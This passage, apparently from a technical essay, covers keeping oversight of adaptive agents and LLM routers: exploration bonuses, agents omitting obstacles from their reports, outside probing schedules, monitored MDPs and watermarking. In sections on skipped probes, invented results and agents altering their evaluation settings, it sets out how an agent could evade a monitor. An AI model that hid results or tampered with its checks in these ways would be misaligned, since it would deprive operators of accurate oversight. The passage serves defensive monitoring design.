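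The bonus is smaller when the router already has more data. On an average request, $v_0$ is about 26 divided by the number of requests that data is worth. In these experiments, the router starts with older data worth 1,164 requests for each model, so the bonus starts at 0.0015 and never exceeds 0.02. On an average request, that is too small for the router ever to try the improved model. With data worth only 33 requests, the bonus would reach 0.073 after about 1,400 idle requests. The router is therefore less likely to discover an improvement in a model that it tested thoroughly before abandoning.

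Requests vary, and on an unusual one the idle model may look better or get a larger bonus. This gives the router some chance of trying that model and finding out whether it has changed. A tight budget reduces this chance, because a router that has overspent temporarily excludes the most expensive model, whatever its bonus.

Taberner-Miller does use forced exploration for models that join later, giving each one 20 requests regardless of its score, because the bonus may be too small to get them tried. The router adopted a good, cheap newcomer in all 80 simulated runs, within about 142 requests, and rejected a bad one every time. An operator could schedule the same trial for idle models, as detection-and-restart algorithms do for unused actions. At Mistral's price, the 20 requests would cost about one cent.

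Other routers make idle models even less likely to be used again. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (Li and Li, 2025) studies a provider that can run only a few models at a time and revises the selection at fixed intervals. Models left out receive no requests and produce no data until the next revision. The router's upper bound on a model's quality depends on the model's past results but not on their age, so it stays the same while the model is idle. This is reasonable under the paper's assumption that each model's average quality is stable, but the router would not detect an update to an idle model.

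*BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) describes a router that chooses among models that take turns improving a program. The router discounts old credit because a model's usefulness changes as the program gets better. Its exploration bonus depends on how often it has used a model, not on how long ago, so the bonus doesn't grow with idle time. Credit for past contributions does expire, so an idle model can look worse over time without any new evidence against it.

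### What agents leave out of their reports

Operators often learn how a task went from the agent's own summary. If an agent can't find a file and doesn't say so, the operator has no reason to suspect that anything has changed. Such omissions also make it hard to tell a change in the environment from a change in reporting. Suppose obstacles block 10% of an agent's tasks and the agent mentions 80% of them. If the operator then switches the agent to a model that mentions only half, the share of tasks with a reported obstacle falls from 8% to 5%, even though obstacles are as common as before.

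| | Tasks blocked | Share of obstacles mentioned | Tasks reported as blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| New model, same environment | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| New model, worse environment | 16% | 50% | 8% |

After the update, conditions seem to have improved although they are the same. If they then get worse, the reports return to their old level, and an operator who compares them with last year's would find no difference. If the operator knew what share of obstacles the agent mentions, dividing the reported number by that share would correct the figures, as importance weights correct for rare actions. But if the agent never mentions a certain kind of obstacle, both the reported number and the share are zero, so this correction can't recover how many there were.

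The full record of a task is a better source, because the software logs a failed attempt to open a file whether or not the agent mentions it. OpenAI describes monitoring the full records, including written reasoning, of GPT-6 Astra and similar models inside the company. An operator who can't read everything could draw a random sample. In this example, a sample of 200 tasks would include about 20 blocked tasks before the change and 32 after it, whatever the reports mentioned. But even a full record contains no error for a file the agent never tried to open.

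Agents also rely on their own reports. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in long tasks it has to replace earlier material with a summary. According to OpenAI, each summary can leave out why an attempted fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can instead keep notes that last for the whole task. This matters when conditions change, because an agent that has recorded that a fix failed due to a missing file can check whether the file is there now. It would have no reason to try the fix again if it remembered only the failure.

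## What can be guaranteed when the monitored system controls its observations?

An agent that writes its own reports controls part of what its operator sees. If it also chooses where to go, it controls nearly all of what the operator sees. The guarantees an operator can make therefore depend on who decides where the data come from. The table lists these guarantees from weakest to strongest.

| Who controls the sampling | What the operator can promise | What must be true | What fails first |
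|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | Its current success rate, and a range for any other policy | The records are honest and rewards have known limits | Detecting changes where the agent never goes |
| The agent, under a fixed probing rule | An alarm within a known average time | The change is large, lasts long enough and lies within reach of the probes | Probes that the agent skips, or changes that fall between them |
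| An outside party that draws the probes at random | The same, plus a count of missing probes | The agent can't influence the draw and doesn't invent results | Invented results |
| An outside party with its own sensors | An alarm that doesn't depend on the agent | The sensors measure what matters and the agent can't alter them | Places without a sensor |

### A range instead of an estimate

Suppose the log contains only trips by route A, and the operator wants to know how a policy would do that takes A on 80% of trips and B on 20%. The trips by A would contribute $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ successes per trip. The trips by B would contribute something between 0 and 0.2, so the policy's success rate is between 0.56 and 0.76. In general, if average rewards lie between 0 and 1,

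$$v_{\text{seen}} \;\le\; v \;\le\; v_{\text{seen}} + p,$$

where $v$ is the policy's average reward, $p$ is the share of its occupancy that the log doesn't cover, and $v_{\text{seen}}$ is what the rest contributes. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) traces intervals of this kind to Manski and Robins, who derived them independently around 1990 for the effects of treatments.

For "always B", $p$ is 1 and the interval runs from 0 to 1. This interval is useless for choosing a route, but it is correct both before and after the bridge opens.

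In tasks with many steps, $p$ can be much larger than the blind spot. Suppose a policy enters an unlogged room at step 11 of a 20-step episode, in 10% of episodes. If it always returned to logged states on the next step, only 0.5% of its occupancy would be unseen. But the log doesn't show where the room leads, so the operator has to count all ten steps from 11 to 20 as unseen, which makes $p$ 5%.

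An assumption about how rewards vary can narrow the interval. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that the average outcome $\mu$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two cases, much like the limit that Valdrighi and colleagues placed on repayment. For an unseen case $x$ and seen cases $x_i$ at distances $d(x_i,x)$, this gives

$$\max_i\,[\mu(x_i) - L\,d(x_i,x)] \;\le\; \mu(x) \;\le\; \min_i\,[\mu(x_i) + L\,d(x_i,x)].$$

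If B runs one kilometre from A and success rates differ by at most 0.1 per kilometre, B's rate is between 0.6 and 0.8. The policy that takes B on 20% of trips then has a success rate between 0.68 and 0.72, an interval one fifth as wide as before.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, where the logged policy never showed certain articles to certain users. They evaluated policies that would have shown some of those combinations in 4.3% to 16.8% of visits. With $L=1$, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than those without the assumption. The original data came from showing articles at random, so they could compare the intervals with a direct estimate. The two consistently overlapped for larger values of $L$.

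The data can prove that a value of $L$ is too small only in the region they cover. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, the fitted model satisfied $L=1$ in 79% of runs with 1,000 records and in almost none with 2,000. They note that outcomes may vary much faster in the unseen region. In the two-route example, B's true rate was 0.5 before the bridge and 0.9 after it. The assumed limit of 0.1 per kilometre was therefore wrong both times, and no trip by A could have revealed this.

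The operator can't avoid such assumptions. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) proves that in a linear model with no limits on the effects, a valid confidence interval can be infinitely long on average if the data don't overlap. Khan and colleagues suggest starting from the decision instead of committing to one value of $L$. For example, one of the Yahoo policies has a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as $L$ is at most 0.5, and people who know the site can judge whether that limit on $L$ is plausible.

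### Partial monitoring

An agent can sometimes choose well without knowing a policy's value. *Partial monitoring* is the theory of repeated decisions in which the feedback depends on the action and may not include the loss. A game is defined by two tables, one giving the loss for each combination of action and outcome and the other giving what the learner observes. The learner knows both tables, and an opponent fixes the sequence of outcomes in advance. Here regret means the learner's extra loss compared with playing the best single action throughout.

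Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use a spam filter as an example.

| Action | Loss if the email is spam | Loss if it isn't | What the filter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label it "spam" | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Label it "not spam" | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Ask the user | $c$ | $c$ | The right answer |

Every partial-monitoring game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes, according to how fast regret must grow over $T$ rounds in the worst case. The last column of the table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

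| Class | Growth of regret | Example | Regret after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | Asking is free | 0 |
| Easy | $\sqrt T$ | Apple tasting | 1,000 |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | Asking costs as much as an error | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | $T$ | The filter can't ask | 1,000,000 |

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) describes apple tasting, a game in which an orchard either sells each apple untasted or tastes it. The orchard loses 1 by selling a rotten apple and 1 by tasting a good one, and only tasting reveals which kind it was. If the average losses of the two actions differ by $g$, the orchard needs about $1/g^2$ tastings to find out which is better. Each tasting adds at most $g$ to the average loss from selling, so learning adds about $1/g$ in total. Choosing the wrong action for all $T$ apples would add $gT$. The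 smaller of the two is never more than $\sqrt T$. The game is easy because tasting adds little loss when the two actions are close, which is when the orchard needs the most information.

This no longer holds when the spam filter incurs a loss of $c=1$ for each question. Its best guess has an average loss of at most 0.5, so each question adds at least 0.5 more loss than guessing would. After $k$ questions, the filter's estimate of the share of spam is off by about $1/\sqrt k$, which can add $T/\sqrt k$ to the loss over $T$ rounds. The losses from asking and from this error balance when $k$ is about $T^{2/3}$. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that the game is easy when $c$ is 0.5 or less.

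Suppose the filter can't request the true labels, and either every email is spam or none is. By the identical-logs argument, the filter labels the same average number of emails "spam" in both cases. Its average losses in the two cases therefore add up to $T$, so it loses at least $T/2$ on average in one of them, even though using one label for every email would have lost nothing. Adding a single informative action, even one with a large loss, changes the game from hopeless to hard.

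Antos, Bartók and Szepesvári (2011) prove in *Non-trivial two-armed partial-monitoring games are bandits* that no game with only two actions belongs to the hard class, so the case of two routes is simpler. If trips by B produce a record of their results, regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt T$. If neither route reveals anything about B, the game is hopeless.

Low regret in this sense doesn't mean that the agent notices changes. Suppose the bridge opens halfway through 10,000 trips, so that B averages 0.7 over the whole run. An agent that always takes A has zero regret compared with the best single route, but it gets 1,000 fewer successes than it would by switching when the bridge opens. The theory also assumes that the feedback table is fixed, but an agent that can change how its operator monitors it can change that table.

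### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to agents that move through states. Its example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in some rooms. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as bad. The robot shouldn't conclude that every action is equally good when nobody is watching, or that breaking a sensor is a way to avoid penalties.

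In a monitored MDP, the environment produces a reward at every step, and a separate process called the *monitor* determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states, such as on and off, which the agent can influence, for example by pressing a button or waiting for the owner. Being monitored can carry a penalty. The agent tries to maximise the total reward, including hidden rewards, minus that penalty.

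If the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances, it can eventually learn the best policy. Otherwise, many possible environments look the same to it, and no algorithm can guarantee the best policy in all of them. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) aim for the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value.

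Their algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In the first, the agent pursues high rewards, gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, and assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. In the second, it looks for rewards it has never seen. After $N$ attempts without seeing a particular reward, the agent treats the chance of seeing it on the next attempt as at most $1-e^{-\beta/N}$, where $\beta$ sets the level of caution. With $\beta=3$, a hundred failed attempts bring this limit down to about 3%, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that it probably can't observe.

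Kazemipour and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of steps on which the agent falls short of its target by more than a chosen margin. The bound is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest chance of observing any reward that isn't permanently hidden. If the monitor shows rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times as large. They also show that no algorithm can avoid the $1/\rho$ factor in a simple bandit version of the problem.

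Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid where a treasure chest gives a reward of 1, a snake gives −10 and some squares have rewards that the agent can never see. The algorithm learned to avoid those squares, while the leading earlier method kept visiting them. It also beat that method in 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it in the other five. But the hidden rewards in this grid were all −10, the lowest possible, so the algorithm's worst-case assumption happened to be right. The researchers also illustrate the opposite case, in which an agent permanently rejects a path whose end it can't see, although the path may lead to treasure.

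In the same grid, monitoring reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 per step, so the best policy switches the monitor off. The agent does this because it has already learned the rewards and gains nothing in a fixed environment by observing them again, not because it is hiding anything. But if a reward changes later, neither the agent nor its operator will see the change. The search for unseen rewards doesn't solve this, because it gives no special priority to rewards the agent has already seen once. In the version with a proof, the search also happens entirely at the start, and in the practical version, the number of search episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

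In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) let agents generalise from monitored states to unmonitored ones. A prediction can then replace the worst-case assumption, but like the smoothness assumption, it relies on a link between the two that the agent can't check in the unmonitored states.

### A fixed probing rule

If a fixed rule decides when to probe, the learner can't choose to stop looking. In Gerogiannis and colleagues' DARLING, for example, the software overrides the learner in every probing episode, so the learner can't skip a probe that it expects to yield little reward. An operator can then guarantee an average detection delay, if the probes can reach the part of the environment that changed.

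The guaranteed detection time depends on the size of the change. With probes of B on 1% of trips and $\alpha=0.01$, detecting the bridge takes about 1,250 trips. If the bridge raised B's success rate only to 0.75, just enough to make B the better route, each probe would provide 0.131 nats of evidence instead of 0.368, and detection would take about 35 probes, or 3,500 trips.

The change also has to last long enough to be detected. If the operator schedules each probe independently at random and the bridge opens for only 100 trips, there is a 37% chance that no probe takes place in that time. Even if one does, a single success at B is only weak evidence of a change.

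A regular schedule can miss a permanent change. If the agent probes B every Monday but the bridge is open only at weekends, the results never change. If the operator drew the days at random, two probes in seven would fall on a weekend, and by recording weekend results separately, the operator would detect the bridge after about 44 probes.

### What if the agent skips probes?

An agent may fail to carry out scheduled probes because no vehicle is free, because the probes lower its score, or because it is avoiding observation. If it carries out a random tenth of them, the results are still a fair sample of B, but there are fewer of them, so detection takes 12,500 trips instead of 1,250.

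But the agent may not choose at random which probes to carry out. Suppose the bridge speeds up only morning trips, and the agent carries out only the evening probes. The completed probes then have the same distribution with or without the bridge, so no number of them will reveal it.

If an outside party draws the probes and keeps the list, it can count the missing ones. Suppose it schedules 100 probes and the agent reports ten results, five of them successes. If the agent had carried out all 100, between 5 and 95 would have succeeded. This is the no-assumption interval again, with the skipped probes as the unseen share. With a missing share $m$ and a success rate $v$ among the completed probes, B's success rate is between

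$$(1-m)\,v \quad\text{and}\quad (1-m)\,v+m,$$

apart from sampling error. If half of the completed probes succeed, the operator can conclude that B is worse than A's 0.7 as long as fewer than 40% of the probes are missing.

An agent that drops results after seeing them can't easily hide that the bridge is open from an operator who counts the probes. With the bridge open, 100 probes would produce about 90 successes and 10 failures. To keep its reported success rate at 0.5, the agent would have to drop about 80 successes, and the operator would notice the missing probes.

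The operator can do better by counting reported failures as a share of all *scheduled* probes. Suppose the agent normally completes 95% of scheduled probes, so this share is 47.5% before the bridge opens. Afterwards it is at most 10%, whichever results the agent drops, because dropping results can't create failures. A drop to 10% provides 0.33 nats of evidence per scheduled probe, so an alarm comes after about 14 probes, or 1,400 trips. To detect a fall in B's success rate, the operator would count reported successes instead. The alarm doesn't show whether B has changed or the agent has stopped complying, but the operator needs to know about both.

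This method works only if the agent can't influence which probes are on the list. If the rule let it choose any 1% of its trips as probes, it could choose trips that revealed nothing and still have no missing probes. The method also fails if the agent invents results, since it could then report as many failures as it liked.

### Testing whether readings are live

Control engineers have a method for detecting one kind of invented data. In a *replay attack*, someone records a plant's sensor readings during normal operation and later feeds them to the control room while interfering with the plant. If the plant normally runs in a steady state, the old readings have the same statistics as genuine new ones, so a monitor that only reads them may not detect the attack.

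*An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) explains *physical watermarking*, a defence against replayed sensor readings. The operator adds a small, secret random signal to the plant's controls. Live readings show the effect of this signal, while recorded readings show the effect of an earlier one.

For a single sensor whose readings average zero, let $y$ be the reading and $\varphi$ the effect that the current watermark should have on it. Let $W$ be the variance of the ordinary noise and $U$ the variance of the watermark's effect. The monitor raises an alarm when

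$$\frac{(y-\varphi)^2}{W} - \frac{y^2}{W+U}$$

exceeds a threshold. The first term is small if the reading contains the current watermark. The average evidence that a replayed reading provides against being live is

$$\frac{U}{W} - \frac12\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{U}{W}\Bigr).$$

This is zero without a watermark, 0.052 nats if the watermark adds 10% to the variance of the readings, and 0.65 nats if it doubles the variance. If successive readings were independent, detecting a replay at $\alpha=0.01$ would take about 88 readings with the weaker watermark and seven with the stronger one. But a stronger watermark disturbs the plant more, so Liu and colleagues look for the signal that makes a replay easiest to detect within a permitted loss of control performance.

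The guarantee can cover more than replays. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) considers a system in which every sensor may be malicious and the controller has no measurements of its own. Under certain conditions on the system, any distortion the sensors add without being detected must have zero average power. The sensors can still report false values occasionally, but not enough to have a lasting effect on performance.

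Random challenges also work for agents if the agent can learn the random signal only by going to the place it reports on. The earlier result assumes that the part of the system that acts is honest and only the sensors may lie, but an agent that both acts and reports knows what it did and could calculate a plausible reading. An outside party could post a new random four-digit code at the far end of route B each day and require it in every report. An agent that stayed on A would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. The code wouldn't prove that the delivery succeeded, or even that the agent took route B, since a second agent could pass the code to it.

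A watermark also tests only what it affects. Small random changes in speed on A could show whether A's speed readings are live, but they would have no effect at B.

### Sensors that the agent doesn't control

All of these checks fail if the agent can rewrite the list of probes or the alarm threshold. OpenAI reported that agents in a 2026 evaluation altered the settings used to measure them. The operator therefore needs to keep the list, the threshold and the incoming data where the agent can't change them.

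An outside party can also collect its own data. If a courier firm shares the results of its 50 daily trips by B, the operator has enough evidence to detect the bridge within a day or so, even if the agent never uses B. The identical-logs argument no longer applies, because the combined data include B.

But the sensor has to measure what matters to the agent. The new bridge might have a low arch that the courier's vans fit under but the agent's trucks don't. The operator would then detect the change in B but wrongly conclude that the agent should use it. Changes also go undetected in places that neither the agent nor the sensors cover, so an outside party with cameras on three roads can't guarantee that a change on a fourth will be detected.

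The outside party can also use its data to check the agent's reports. With the bridge open, an agent that wants to report a 50% success rate on B without dropping any results has to change about 40 of every 100 results from success to failure. If the operator asks the recipients about a random tenth of the probes, it finds the first false report after 2.5 checks on average, which takes about 2,500 trips if 1% of trips are probes. This is much faster than comparing averages. If the operator instead sent its own vehicle along B once per thousand trips, it would need about 12,500 trips to detect that the bridge is open.

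### Are external probes worth their cost and danger?

An external probe usually costs more than one the agent makes itself. Suppose hiring a vehicle costs as much as five successes, 25 times what the agent loses on one of its own probes. With one change per 50,000 trips and 12.5 probes needed for an alarm, the best schedule is about one probe every 316 trips. Over those 50,000 trips, the price of the probes and the losses from delay total about 1,580 successes, five times the 316 successes lost when the agent makes its own probes on their best schedule. An agent that never probed would lose 10,000. On these figures, external probes are worthwhile up to a price of about 200 successes each.

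External probes are the better choice if the agent's own results might be false and the change is likely to happen. If a bridge has only a 1 in 100 chance of opening, an agent that never probes loses 100 successes on average, and hiring a vehicle is worthwhile only if a probe costs less than the value of about two successes. It is cheaper to let the agent make most of the probes and have an outside party check a random few.

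Giving an outside party control over probes also creates a risk, because anyone who took over that channel could send the agent's vehicles wherever they liked. The operator can limit the harm by allowing only probes from an approved list, but then places not on the list will never be probed. In a chemical plant or a hospital, even an approved probe can cause harm if conditions have changed since its approval.

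Danger matters most when the agent can detect a change only by suffering its effects. On the mountain road with the landslide, for example, the agent has about three accidents before the alarm. Probing more often makes both the alarm and those accidents happen sooner, and it adds other accidents while the road is still in its normal state. An outside party that measured the slope directly could detect the landslide without sending anyone up the road.
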